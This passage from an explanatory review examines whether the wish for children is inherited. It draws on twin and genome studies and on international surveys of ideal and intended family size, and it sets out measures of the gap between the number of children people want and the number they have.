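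The demographer Richard Udry had predicted something similar in 1996. He expected people with different inclinations to behave alike where custom dictates when to marry and how many children to have, and to behave differently once they can choose. Mills and Tropf also describe a study of 100,000 pairs of siblings born between 1810 and 1870 in the Dutch province of Zeeland. Heritability rose there too as birth rates fell, especially among women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate.

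The estimates vary a good deal, as these figures from Mills and Tropf's review show:

| Twins | Trait | Heritability, women | Heritability, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, born 1880–1890 | Number of children | 0.43 | – |
| Sweden, born 1915–1929 | Number of children | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Denmark, born 1953–1959 | Number of children | about 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Denmark, born 1953–1959 | Age at first attempt to conceive | 0.52 | 0.35 |
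| United Kingdom, born 1930–1939 | Age at first birth | 0.35 | – |
| Denmark, born 1931–1952 | Age at first birth | 0.002 | – |

Some of this variation comes from differences in method. Many studies of age at first birth leave out childless women, and when researchers included them in the British data, the estimates changed a lot and in no consistent direction.

Kohler and colleagues concluded that genes act mainly on motives for having children, because genetic effects were largest where people controlled their births. But women born after 1955 also had more freedom to study, earn and choose a husband, and Kohler and Rodgers acknowledge that genes affecting ability or attractiveness may have begun to matter more for that reason.

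Age at the first attempt to conceive reflects the wish for children more directly than the number of children does, because it doesn't depend on how easily a couple conceives. It was also more heritable, but only about 10% of the genetic variation in the number of children was shared with it, so most of the genetic influence on family size came from something other than when people started trying. Age at the first attempt is still an imperfect measure of the wish, since people usually need a partner first.

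### Genes and the number of children people want

Warren Miller's model runs from traits through desires and intentions to births, and he looked for genetic effects at the earlier steps. Mills and Tropf report that both the attractions and the drawbacks people saw in having children were heritable in his work. *Biodemographic modeling of the links between fertility motivation and fertility outcomes* (Miller, Bard and colleagues, 2010) used a survey of Americans that began in 1979 to compare motives recorded by 1982 with births up to 2002. Genetic differences affected how many children people desired, and through that desire both the timing of the next child and the final number. Plans about when to have a child showed no genetic variation.

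This is the best evidence from twin and family studies that genes influence a wish for children. It has an advantage over the Finnish surveys of baby longing, which relied on memory, because people stated their desires about twenty years before researchers counted the births.

Rodgers, Hunter and Kohler returned to the same survey when its members were 47 to 55 and had finished having children. They compared twins, full siblings and half-siblings on the number of children they had expected at about 21 and the number they eventually had. Heritability was 0.18 for expectations and 0.15 for births among men, and 0.05 and 0.38 among women. They report that 92% of the genetic variation in women's expectations overlapped with that in births, against 25% for men, but the heritability of women's expectations was itself very low. The sample also included only dozens of twin pairs. Expectations correlated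 at 0.95 between identical twin sisters and only 0.12 between full sisters, far from the two-to-one ratio that simple genetic effects would produce. The study also measured expected rather than desired family size.

A larger study, *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility?* (Briley, Tropf and Mills, 2016), combined 2,606 pairs of American and British twins. It found no heritable differences in family size after accounting for age at first marriage and first birth, education, personality and cognitive ability, which leaves no genetic variation for a separate wish for children to explain. However, the study never asked people what they wanted, and someone with a strong wish for a family is likely to marry and have children early, so controlling for timing may also remove the effect of an inherited wish. The study also assigned childless Americans over 50 a first birth at 50, and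 used 45 as the limit in the British sample. Its measure of timing therefore already contained much of the information about who had no children, which would make it a good predictor of family size regardless of genetic influence.

### Searching the genome

Genome studies measure DNA directly, so they don't depend on comparing twins. A genome-wide association study tests millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs, one at a time, to see whether a particular version is associated with a trait. With so many tests, chance alone would produce thousands of apparent hits, so researchers accept an association only if one that strong would arise by chance in fewer than 5 in 100 million tests.

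*Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (Barban, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) used data on age at first birth from 251,151 people and on number of children from 343,072. It found 12 regions of the genome that affected one or both, and Barban and colleagues judged that genes in these regions probably play a part in reproduction and infertility. A later search by Mathieson and colleagues (2023) covered 785,604 people of European descent and found 43 regions. According to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, these regions also affect age at puberty, sex hormones, age at menopause and endometriosis, a disease that can cause infertility.

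The clearest genetic signals therefore relate more to the body than to motives. Genes may hardly influence the wish for children, or the wish may depend on thousands of tiny effects spread over the genome, while a few genes for hormones have effects large enough to detect. A Swedish twin study, *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, has a similar difficulty, because its data could not separate people who didn't want children from people who couldn't have them.

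Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, estimated that all common DNA differences together account for about 10% of the variation in number of children among British and Dutch women, and 15% of the variation in age at first birth. Polygenic scores, which add up the effects of measured DNA differences, predict much less. In two American samples totalling nearly 19,000 people, *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research* found that they explained less than 1% of the variation in childlessness, while marriage, education, religion and other social factors explained 19% to 46%.

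Twin studies may exaggerate heritability, which would account for part of the gap between the 30% and 10% estimates. Genome studies may also miss real effects by pooling people from different countries and generations. If the Danish results are right, a gene that affects women born in 1960 may have no effect on women born in 1930, and averaging the two groups would hide the effect.

Much of what looks like a genetic tendency to start a family late may be a genetic tendency to stay in education. In British data, *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* reports a genetic correlation of 0.81 between years of education and age at first birth, where 1 would mean that the same DNA differences raise both. The genetic correlation between education and number of children was −0.35.

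### Selection after contraception

If people now have children mainly because they decide to, those who want them more should leave more descendants. In a comment on the online essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), Shoshannah Tekofsky predicted that within a few generations everyone alive would descend from people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive. That may be true, but not everyone would necessarily inherit the wish. Even a wish that doubled births and always passed from mother to daughter would need about 13 generations to spread.

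Family size is only weakly inherited. Geneticists predict the response to selection with the breeder's equation, which multiplies heritability by the difference between the average parent, counted once per child, and the average person. The British women in Briley and colleagues' sample had 2.05 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.19. Women with large families contribute more children, so the average child had a mother with about 2.74 children, a difference of 0.69. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would have about 0.2 more children each, if nothing else changed. With the heritability of 0.1 from the genome studies, the rise would be 0.07, which a bad economic decade could easily cancel.

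Collins and Page (2018) added heritable fertility to United Nations population projections in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They assumed that births stop falling near the replacement level and that heritability stays at 0.3. On those assumptions, according to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman in 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability.

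In an earlier forecast of this kind, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in births in rich countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. Instead, Finland's rate fell sharply, and the American rate is still well below replacement. Selection may still have been raising births slightly, but other changes overwhelmed it.

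*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* disputes the idea that inherited high fertility is enough to keep a population growing. Birth rates are falling even in groups that have large families, and in some of these groups they are already below replacement. Children also don't always stay in their parents' group or have large families themselves. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have three children each, half of them daughters, and 60% of the daughters stay in the group and have large families. Each woman is then succeeded by an average of 0.9 daughters like her, and the group shrinks unless outsiders join it.

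Families pass on religion, values and expectations as well as genes, and a projection based on parent-child resemblance need not distinguish between them. The distinction matters a great deal for the question of evolved motives. If large families persist because parents raise their children in a demanding faith, genetic selection may play no part, and the growth can stop as soon as the children leave the faith. One author of the Collins and Page paper, replying on Overcoming Bias, accepted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rebound above replacement, and called for more research on how culture and heritability interact.

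It is also unclear which genes contraception favours. The negative genetic correlation between schooling and number of children suggests that selection now favours genes that lead people to leave education early, and some of these people may want children no more than anyone else. Heritability in Denmark rose and fell within a few decades, so genes that raise births in one generation may not raise them in the next.

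### What heritable differences say about adaptation

Heritability measures differences between people, so it is a poor guide to the traits they share. Genes give nearly everyone five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. A twin study would likewise not detect an inherited wish for a child if it were equally strong in everyone. The Danish women born between the two peaks may therefore have wanted children as much as their grandmothers did, even though their family sizes showed little heritability.

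High heritability doesn't show that a wish is an adaptation either. Kohler and Rodgers quote the psychologist Eric Turkheimer's "first law" of behaviour genetics, that all human behaviour is heritable. Years of schooling are heritable, but that doesn't mean natural selection built a mechanism for getting degrees. Genes could affect how many children people want by making them more tender toward infants, which fits the sex-and-care account, or more inclined to follow the norms around them, which fits the learned-want account. Researchers could test the first possibility by asking twins separately about tenderness and about wanting a future child. If the genetic influences on the two answers were identical, there would be little reason to think people inherit a separate wish for children.

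Heritable variation is mild evidence against consistent past selection for a stronger wish for children, though. If a stronger wish had reliably led to more descendants for hundreds of thousands of years, selection should have removed most of the genetic differences in its strength. If Miller and colleagues are right that such differences remain, the wish may have had little effect on births until people could act on it, as the argument from weak selection holds. The differences could also have survived because the strength that selection favored varied between places or between good and bad years.

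## Surveys of how many children people want

Surveys measure how many children people want on average as well as how much people differ, so they can detect a desire that everyone shares, which twin studies cannot. Demographers commonly use at least five different questions, and the answers depend heavily on which one is asked.

### Five ways to ask

Since 1936, the American polling company Gallup has asked people what number of children is ideal for families in general. Population Connection, a group that campaigns against population growth, objects in Starkey's *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility* (2022) that a woman who wants no children herself can truthfully answer "two".

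Other pollsters ask people how many children would be ideal for themselves. In Finland, they ask what that number "is or would have been", so that people past childbearing age can answer too (Väestöliitto, *Lastensaantiajatuksia käsitelleet Perhebarometrit 2000-luvulla*, 2023). Lyman Stone collected answers from 141 countries for the Institute for Family Studies, an American organisation that promotes marriage and family life. He prefers questions in which people assume they have enough resources and then say "how many children would be ideal for you, personally, to have".

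Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover mainly poorer countries, ask people how many children they would have if they could choose freely. They ask parents to think back to the time before their first child, to keep accidental births out of the answer. But a mother of four may be reluctant to say "three" if it feels like wishing away one of her children.

A fourth question is whether people want a child, or another one. Gaml-Sørensen, Stokholm and colleagues (2026), in *Fertility intentions in young Danish adults*, asked Danes aged 20 to 28 "Do you want to have children/more children?" Those who said yes then gave the total number of biological children they wished for. Both questions are about wishes, although the title refers to intentions. American interviewers asked couples about intentions more directly, with the question "Do you and [partner] intend to have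 a(nother) baby at some time?"

The same people can give different answers when asked how many children are best for a family and how many they intend to have. In *People in France want fewer children*, Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon used the French part of the Generations and Gender Survey, a study of family life that about 20 countries are running. In 2024, French women of all ages thought 2.3 children was the best number for a family, on average, but those aged 18 to 24 intended to have only 1.9.

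In the United States the two measures have moved in opposite directions. Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports that the share of adults who prefer families with three or more children rose by about nine percentage points between 2011 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* reports a drop from 2.3 in 2012 to 1.8 in 2023 in the average number of children that people in that age group had or intended to have.

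Gallup suggests that births may have fallen more because of practical difficulties than changing attitudes, since the ideal family size has held up. This does not follow, because people can want fewer children for themselves without changing their opinion about families in general. Pew's figures don't settle the question either, since people could intend to have fewer children because the obstacles grew or because they want fewer.

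### How two became the usual answer

Americans named 3.6 children on average as the ideal number for a family in 1936, and the figure stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 until 1967. By 1973 it had dropped to 2.8. Gallup connects the fall with changing norms and with alarm about overpopulation after the 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*. Most Americans preferred at least three children until 1970, but fewer than 30% did in 1986 and 1990. The average has since moved between 2.4 and 2.7.

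The 2025 average of 2.7 overstates the typical American's answer. Of every 100 adults, 40 said two, 27 said three, 15 said four or more, and 6 said one or none. The median answer among the 88 who gave a number was two, but the few who named large numbers pulled up the average.

Agreement on two children is stronger in Europe. Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014), in *Two Is Best?*, combined 168 surveys of women of reproductive age, conducted in 37 countries between 1979 and 2012. About six in ten women considered two children ideal, with little difference between regions, and the average ideal was around 2.2 in most countries. In countries where women had once preferred larger families, preferences moved toward two. France continued in this direction after the study ended. Between 1998 and 2024, the share of French adults who thought two was best rose from 47% to 65%, while the share who preferred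 three or more fell from 50% to 29%.

Two children is now the most common ideal family size in most regions, although larger families remain more popular in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Xinhua's report on a United Nations survey of young adults in 73 countries (*Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable*, 2026).

Demographers call this agreement the two-child norm. A norm is a common preference that people also expect others to follow, and that expectation may influence their survey answers. In France in 2005, more people under 30 intended to have three or more children than one or none. By 2024, more intended to have one or none (27% of women and 35% of men) than three or more (22% and 15%). Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon conclude that young people now tend to see two children as a maximum, where it used to be a minimum.

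### Where the wanted number is below two

The average number of children people want can fall below two even when two is by far the most common answer. For example, if 50 out of 100 people want two children, 15 want three, 20 want one and 15 want none, the average is 1.65.

Austria was an early case of low intended family size. Sobotka (2009) found that Austrian women born in the mid-1950s intended to have fewer than two children on average throughout their reproductive lives, although the two-child norm clearly dominated there. According to Berrington's *Fertility desires, intentions and behaviour*, the European Union's regular opinion survey, Eurobarometer, found an average ideal of about 1.7 children among younger Germans and Austrians in 2001. These were exceptions at the time, as Sobotka and Beaujouan found almost no other survey up to 2012 with an average ideal below 1.9.

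Intentions to have fewer than two children have since become common among young adults. In France, the average number of children that women under 30 intended to have fell from 2.5 in 2005 to 1.9 in 2024, while the average for men of the same age fell from 2.3 to 1.8. In *Intended, ideal, and actual fertility in 11 European countries*, Friedrich and Bujard (2025) found that average intentions among women aged 18 to 29 in the Generations and Gender Survey ranged from 1.82 children in Finland to 2.47 in Moldova. American women aged 20 to 24 planned to have an average of 2.3 children in 2012 and 1.5 in 2023, the steepest fall of any group in Pew's analysis.

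In China's official surveys, the number of children people intend to have started lower and fell more slowly. The Standard's *China sees double changes of population and family with low fertility rate* reports that couples of childbearing age intended to have an average of 1.76 children in 2017 and 1.64 in 2021, and that the figure was 1.54 for people born in the 1990s and 1.48 for those born in the 2000s. These are also intentions, and in 2017 the law still allowed most Chinese couples no more than two children.

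The gap between ideal and expected family size is greatest in South Korea. In a government committee's survey, 71% of respondents named two or more children as ideal, according to The Korea Times' *Study shows gap between ideal, actual number of children among Koreans* (2026). But they expected to have an average of 1.07, judging by births and plans, as Lee (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. In a 2025 survey, which Kim (2026) described for the news agency Newspim, only 35% of Koreans aged 19 to 49 planned or wanted children. The other 65% include parents who already have as many children as they want, so they are not all people who want none.

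| Country and year | What people named | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Best number for a family, all adults | 2.7 | Gallup |
| United States, 2023 | Children already born plus those intended, ages 20–39 | 1.8 | Pew Research Center |
| France, 2024 | Best number for a family, women aged 18–49 | 2.3 | Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon |
| France, 2024 | Number intended in all, women under 30 | 1.9 | Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon |
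| Denmark, 2024–2025 | Number wished for, ages 20–28 | 2.2 | Gaml-Sørensen and colleagues |
| Finland, 2022 | Best number for oneself, ages 20–45 | 2.0 | Väestöliitto |
| China, 2021 | Number intended, couples of childbearing age | 1.64 | The Standard |
| South Korea, 2026 | Number expected, adults | 1.07 | Lee |

The Danish figure may overstate how many children young people want, because it leaves out the 11% who were unsure whether they wanted any. If they wanted one child each on average, including them would lower the figure to about 2.1. Only 36% of the young people invited took part, and those who want a family may have been more likely to do so.

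The average number of children people consider ideal for themselves has also fallen below two at least once. In Finland, the average was 2.45 in 2007, 1.75 in 2018 and 2.0 in 2022, excluding people with more than three children. Little in a population's inherited psychology could fall and partly recover that quickly.

### People who want none

Researchers usually call people "childless" if they have no children but want or wanted them, and "childfree" if they do not want any. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal of Michigan State University count people as childfree only if they have no children, do not plan to have any and do not wish they had. A survey that asked only about plans would group an infertile couple who long for a baby with a couple who never wanted one.

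Much of the widely quoted American evidence is about expectations. In Pew surveys, the share of adults under 50 without children who thought they were unlikely ever to have any rose from 37% in 2018 to 44% in 2021 (TIME, *More American Adults Say They Don’t Expect to Have a Child*, 2021) and 47% in 2023 (Deseret News, 2024).

Pew also asked people under 50 who did not expect to have children why not. According to Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024), 64% of the women and 50% of the men said one reason was that they just didn't want them, while 13% cited infertility or another medical problem. If the group had about as many women as men, about 57% of it did not want children and was therefore childfree in the strict sense. That is roughly 27% of all adults under 50 without children. Among people over 50 without children, the most common explanation was that "it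 just never happened", which describes neither a firm decision against having children nor an unfulfilled wish for them.

In the Finnish survey, only 21% of childless people aged 20 to 45 said their ideal number of children was zero. But among those aged 35 to 45, 74% of women and 54% of men did not intend to have any. Many of them must have given up a wish for children.

Even on the stricter measure, the share of people who want no children has grown. The University of Helsinki describes a study that compared Finns of different generations at the same age. Among 25-year-old women, 2% of those born in the late 1970s and 9% of those born in the early 1980s gave zero as their ideal number of children, compared with 22% of those born in the late 1980s and 21% of those born in the early 1990s. The share among men rose similarly, from about 5% to about 25%. Education, income and employment explained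 little of the change, so the researchers suspect a cultural shift. However, the interviews took place between 2007 and 2018, and the Finnish average has since recovered, so some of these young people may have been postponing the decision more than ruling out children.

In 2012, about nine in ten people aged 20 to 39 in the United States had or planned to have at least one child, compared with about three-quarters in 2023. An older Gallup analysis, *Desire to Have Children Alive and Well in America*, found that almost all Americans had children, planned to have them, or wished they had done so when younger. In France, the share who intended to remain childless rose from 6% to 12% between 2005 and 2024. In Denmark, about 8% of people in their twenties want no children.

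People who want no children do not seem to see more drawbacks in having them. Väestöliitto asked respondents to rate how much certain considerations mattered to their own decision. The strain of pregnancy and birth mattered about equally to Finns whose ideal was zero children (an average of 3.59) and those who wanted at least one (3.42). The lifelong joy a child brings averaged 2.02 in the first group and 4.31 in the second. The sex-and-care account could explain this as a difference in how much tenderness people expect to feel. But the ratings would look the same if people differed in an inherited wish for a child and afterwards explained it as an expectation of joy.

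Many young adults have mixed feelings about having children. In *The ambivalent childbearing motivations among young adults*, Gauthier, Mynarska and Alkoç (2026) followed Warren Miller's model and gave people without children in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Norway one score for the attractions they saw in parenthood and another for the drawbacks. Those aged 18 to 29 mostly saw both, with slightly higher scores for the drawbacks. Those aged 30 to 49 were mostly negative, partly because people who liked the idea of children were more likely to have had some already and so were not in this group.

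### How firm the answers are

Máire Ní Bhrolcháin and Éva Beaujouan, whose argument Berrington summarises, think that many people have no number of children in mind until an interviewer asks, and then put an answer together from their own experience, their friends' families and what society regards as normal. Their preference becomes clearer over the years as they discuss children with a partner, look for somewhere to live and find out how much time a job leaves them. On this view, a 20-year-old who says "two" may be reporting the norm because they have not yet formed a preference of their own.

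About 20% of childless men and women aged 30 in the United Kingdom said they did not know whether they would have children. In France, 17% of childless people under 25 and 20% of those aged 25 to 29 were unsure. Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan note, however, that some people who say "don't know" are quite sure they want a child and unsure only whether they will find a partner or be able to conceive.

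Answers also shift over a few years. About a quarter of the Germans in Nitsche and Lee's pandemic study changed their ideal number of children. During the recession after 2008, ideal family size fell abruptly in Greece but held steady in Italy, according to N-IUSSP, an online magazine on population research. Differences between age groups can also reverse. In 2023, Gallup found that younger Americans were more likely than older ones to favour large families, but two years later adults under 30 leaned toward one or two children. Either opinion changed very quickly or the differences between age groups are too small for a poll to measure reliably.

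Parents may also adjust their ideals to the children they have. In the Finnish data, 86% of people with three or more children named three or more as their ideal, and 14% said two. Among parents of two, only 2% to 3% would have preferred one or none. Some of this agreement is expected, because people who want three children are more likely to have three. But American mothers described 12% of their births as unwanted, so it would be surprising if Finnish parents so rarely had more children than they wanted. Many of them probably came to want the number of children they had.

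People can also sincerely want a certain number of children without wanting it strongly. In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, Behrman, Marshall and Keusch showed 1,785 American women aged 18 to 35 descriptions of families that differed in number of children, income, working hours, marital status and family policies, and asked which they preferred. When the other features varied too, the women did not prefer families with two children to those with none, one or three, though they did prefer them to families with four. Being married and having enough money for the bills mattered more than having two children.

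Behrman and colleagues conclude that the preference for two children is weak, but an average can hide strong preferences that point in different directions. If half the women strongly wanted two children and half strongly wanted none, families with two children and families with none would come out equal on average. The experiment shows that the women do not share a strong preference for two. To learn whether individual women care much about the number, the researchers would have to compare each woman's choices with the number she wants for herself.

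Stated wishes predict behaviour to some extent. When China let all couples have a second child, births rose only among women who had already said they wanted two or more, according to SCCEI's *China's Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want*, a summary of research by the economists Hanming Fang, Chang Liu and Shenghui Yang. This suggests that the women's answers were more than politeness to the interviewer. Average plans can also be stable for years. American women aged 20 to 24 in 2002 had or planned an average of 2.4 children. Ten years later the average for the same generation was 2.5, although by their early forties they had fewer children than that.

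### What an inherited wish would look like

If natural selection had given people a wish for a particular number of children, that number should be similar everywhere and change slowly. The women in the Burkina Faso trial wanted six children and their husbands nine, while young Danes want about two. Americans' ideal family size fell by almost one child in a few years around 1970. That ideal was for families in general, but personal ideals and intentions have also fallen quickly in Finland and France. It is therefore very unlikely that people evolved to want a particular number of children.

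People may still have inherited a weak wish for children, but for no particular number. They might want children somewhat, find that each one takes more time and money than it did for their grandparents, and stop at two. A shared norm explains the popularity of two just as well, and it also explains why so few people want exactly one. Among Danes who wanted children, only about 1.5% wished for one child, while 88% wished for two or three. If a weak wish were competing with rising demands on time and money, many people should have moved from two children to one before anyone decided to have none. But in France the shares intending one child and none each rose by six points, and in Finland the ideal family size fell mainly because more people wanted no children. The direct-want account could still fit these findings if people vary in how strongly they want a child and those with the weakest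 wish drop out first.

That reply could also explain the sudden increase in young Finns who want no children. Perhaps about a fifth of people never much wanted a child but answered "two" because everyone did, until it became acceptable to say "none". Udry's argument that freedom of choice brings out inherited differences implies the same thing, and twin registers could test it. Among people born after 1985, identical twins should agree about wanting no children clearly more often than fraternal twins do, and the difference should be larger than in earlier generations. If the two kinds of twins agree about equally often, the new ideal probably spread from person to person, as the learned-want account holds.

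## How large the gap between wanted and achieved family size is

In most rich countries, people want more children on average than they have, but estimates of the gap vary widely. Among American women near the end of their reproductive years, published estimates of the share who have fewer children than they wanted range from 3.5% to 35%. Some researchers instead report the gap as a fraction of a child. Hardly any survey asks people directly whether they had fewer children than they wanted, so researchers compare a stated wish with the number of births. Most of the variation comes from which wish they use and how old people were when they stated it.

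### Five measures applied to ten women

Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway identified five ways of measuring the gap, two for whole populations and three for individuals. An invented group of ten women shows how much the choice of measure matters. At 22, nine of the women want two children and one wants three, an average of 2.1. By 45, five of the nine who wanted two have two, one has three, two have one and one has none. The woman who wanted three has two. Four of the ten women therefore have fewer children than they wanted, and the average is 1.7.

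The cohort measure compares the average number of children a generation wanted in early adulthood with the average number it eventually had. For these ten women, the gap is 0.4 children. The longitudinal measure compares the number each woman wanted in early adulthood with the number she had, and by this measure four of the ten (40%) fell short. Those four had five fewer children in total than they wanted, but another woman had one more than she wanted, so the average reflects a net shortfall of four.

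The other two measures for individuals use what women say near the end of their reproductive years. The number measure compares the number of children a woman considers ideal at that age with the number she has. The another-child measure counts the women who still want a baby. Suppose that at 45, two of the four women still name a higher number than they have, and one still wants a baby. The number measure then gives 20% and the another-child measure gives 10%.

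The period measure compares the average wanted number of children with the total fertility rate. Suppose women in every generation want 2.1 children on average and have 1.7, but postponed births lower the total fertility rate by a tenth, to 1.53. The gap is then 0.57.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the ten women |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Average wanted number and the total fertility rate | 0.57 of a child |
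| Cohort | Average number wanted at 22 and average number of children at 45 | 0.4 of a child |
| Longitudinal | Each woman's wish at 22 and her own family at 45 | 40% fell short |
| Number | Each woman's ideal at 45 and her own family | 20% fell short |
| Another-child | Whether each woman still wants a baby at 45 | 10% fell short |

### Comparing averages

The period measure is the easiest to calculate because it needs only a recent survey and the year's birth statistics. It also reflects current conditions, which makes it useful to governments. Its main bias comes from postponed births. In 2008, the demographer John Bongaarts reduced this bias by using a total fertility rate adjusted for postponement. He compared that rate with the average ideal family size in the European Union's regular opinion survey and found an average shortfall of 0.44 births per woman across 13 countries.

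The adjustment does not help if the survey question is a poor measure of what people want. Americans' average ideal for families in general, 2.7 children according to Gallup, is 1.1 above the country's 2025 total fertility rate of 1.57. The average number of children that Americans in their twenties and thirties had or planned in 2023, 1.8 according to Pew, is only about 0.2 above that rate, which makes the first period gap about five times the second.

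Postponement does not distort the cohort measure. Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019), in *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility*, applied it to 19 European countries and the United States. They compared the number of children that women aged 20 to 24 said they wanted, mostly in surveys from the 1990s, with the average number that women born in the same years, mostly the early 1970s, had by about age 40.

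In every country, the women had fewer children than their generation had wanted. The gap was more than 0.6 of a child in Italy, Greece and Spain, between 0.3 and 0.4 in the Baltic states, and smaller in the Czech Republic and Hungary. Austrian women had wanted 1.95 children and had 1.67, a gap of 0.28. The gap was also fairly small in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was larger in Norway and the Netherlands because women there had wanted so many children when they were young (2.46 and 2.32), not because they had especially few.

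Beaujouan and Berghammer also compared the share of women who wanted no children with the share who had none. In Austria, 5.8% had wanted none and 19.9% had none, a difference of 14 percentage points. If those extra 14 women in every 100 had each wanted two children, their childlessness would account for a gap of 0.28 children per woman, as large as the whole Austrian shortfall. Some mothers had fewer children than they wanted and others had more, but these differences may largely cancel out in the average. In Spain and Italy, about 22% of women had no children, roughly 20 points more than had wanted none. By the same calculation, childlessness would account for 0.4 children per woman, at most two-thirds of the gap. In most of central and eastern Europe, only 10% to 12% of women remained childless.

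For some of the countries, the study also compared women by level of education, using the number of children they said they wanted at 25 to 29, when most had finished studying. Highly educated women had wanted about as many children as other women but usually had fewer, so their gap was the largest in most countries. In Spain and Switzerland it was about 0.9 children for the most educated women and 0.3 for the least educated. In Italy it was 0.6 to 0.7 at every level. In the United Kingdom, the least educated women had almost no gap, and Beaujouan and Berghammer suggest that unintended births partly explain this.

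The figures for single countries are approximate. The surveys included only 266 Czech women aged 20 to 24, and 27% of German women that age gave no clear answer about whether they wanted a child, or another one. The ranking of countries also depends on the measure. A 2010 study by Tomáš Sobotka and Wolfgang Lutz, cited by Beaujouan and Berghammer, used the period measure, adjusted for postponement. It found an average gap of 0.34 for the European Union, about the same as in the cohort study, but the gap was largest in central and eastern Europe (0.44) and only moderate in the south. A European average of 0.3 to 0.4 therefore looks fairly solid, but it is unclear which region has the largest gap.

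The weakness of the cohort measure is that people may change their minds about how many children they want. Beaujouan and Berghammer mention American women first interviewed as young adults in 1962, who wanted 3.67 children on average but had 2.67. Americans' ideal family size fell by almost one child around 1970, while many of these women were still of childbearing age. Much of the gap may reflect a change in what they wanted, but a comparison of averages can't show how much.

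### Following the same people

By interviewing the same people more than once, researchers can find out who had fewer children than they intended, and how many fewer. *The Correspondence between Fertility Intentions and Behavior in the United States* (Morgan and Rackin, 2010) did this for Americans born between 1957 and 1964. At 24, women intended to have 2.22 children on average, and they eventually had 1.97. The average gap of 0.25 is modest, but 35% of the women and 43% of the men had fewer children than they had intended.

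*Preferences, Partners, and Parenthood* reports that about 43% of the women, and 34% to 36% of the men, had exactly the number of children they had intended. After also counting those who had fewer, that leaves about 22% of each sex who had more. Each of these women had at least one extra child, so for the average gap across all women to reach 0.25 children, the women who fell short must have had at least 1.3 fewer children than they intended, on average.

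The longitudinal measure connects a person's own wish with the outcome, but young adults' wishes are unstable, so it may count a woman of 45 as falling short of a number she gave up at 28 without regret. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway argue that the right comparison depends on why the wish changed. If a woman learned that she liked life with one child, her later wish is the better guide. If she lowered her number because she never found a suitable partner, the early wish may be. They think both happen, and surveys seldom record enough to tell which occurred.

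Asking women when they are older reduces the problem. *Late fertility intentions increase over time in Austria* compares the number of children Austrian women wanted at 34 to 36 with the number they finally had. Women born in the 1950s fell short by 0.14 of a child, and women born between 1970 and 1974 by 0.24. The second figure is close to the 0.28 that Beaujouan and Berghammer found for roughly the same generation, starting from what women wanted at 20 to 24. The surveys differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the Austrian gap was still there at about 35, when women knew much more about their partners, jobs and health, and did not come from women changing their minds in their twenties.

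In the United States, the gap seems to have grown since Morgan and Rackin's generation. Yeatman's slides *Unrealized Fertility Over the Life Course* (2026) cite a 2023 study by Karen Guzzo and Sarah Hayford, which found that women's completed fertility was 0.3 to 0.5 of a child below what they had intended early in life. According to Badolato and Hayford, the same study shows that Americans have become more likely to miss or revise their early goals. Missing a goal and revising one both widen the gap, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more people are disappointed.

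Other researchers check people's plans after only a few years. Harknett and Hartnett (2014), in *The gap between births intended and births achieved in 22 European countries*, compared surveys from 2004 and 2007 and found that about 60 births occurred for every 100 that people had intended. Some of the missing children may have been born later, for example in 2010. The 60 births also probably include some that nobody had planned, so fewer than 60 of the 100 intended births probably happened on time. They also found that the shortfall varied with people's age, whether they had a partner, whether they were already mothers and how strong their intention was.

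Casterline and Han (2017) note in *Unrealized fertility* that European studies that follow people's plans commonly show that people who intend to have no more children rarely have another, but people who intend to have another often do not. Preventing a birth is easier to do alone than having a child, which usually takes a willing partner and a successful pregnancy.

### Asking people in their forties

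The number measure needs only one interview, and it can show who had more children than they wanted as well as who had fewer. It can understate shortfalls, because parents may adjust their ideal to match the family they have. It can also overstate them, because people may name a number without considering money, health and other circumstances.

*Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size* (Lazzari and Beaujouan, 2026) applies this measure to 6,465 women and 4,589 men aged 42 to 50 in ten countries in Europe and Latin America. The average number of children women considered ideal for themselves ranged from 2.19 in Austria to 2.65 in Moldova, while the average number they had was below two in every country. The gap for women was smallest in the Czech Republic, at 0.42, and largest in the United Kingdom, at 0.73. Between a third and a half of the women, and between a quarter and a half of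 the men, had fewer children than their ideal, though some of the men may still have more.

Friedrich and Bujard found similar gaps, of 0.42 to 0.63 children, for women aged 40 to 49 in 11 European countries. They used the same international survey programme as Lazzari and Beaujouan, so the two findings are not independent.

Only 2% to 4% of the women in Lazzari and Beaujouan's study had more children than their ideal, compared with about 22% of American women who had more than they had intended at 24. The countries differ in how common accidental births are, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Most mothers with an unplanned child probably raise their ideal to include the child, as many Finnish parents seem to have done.

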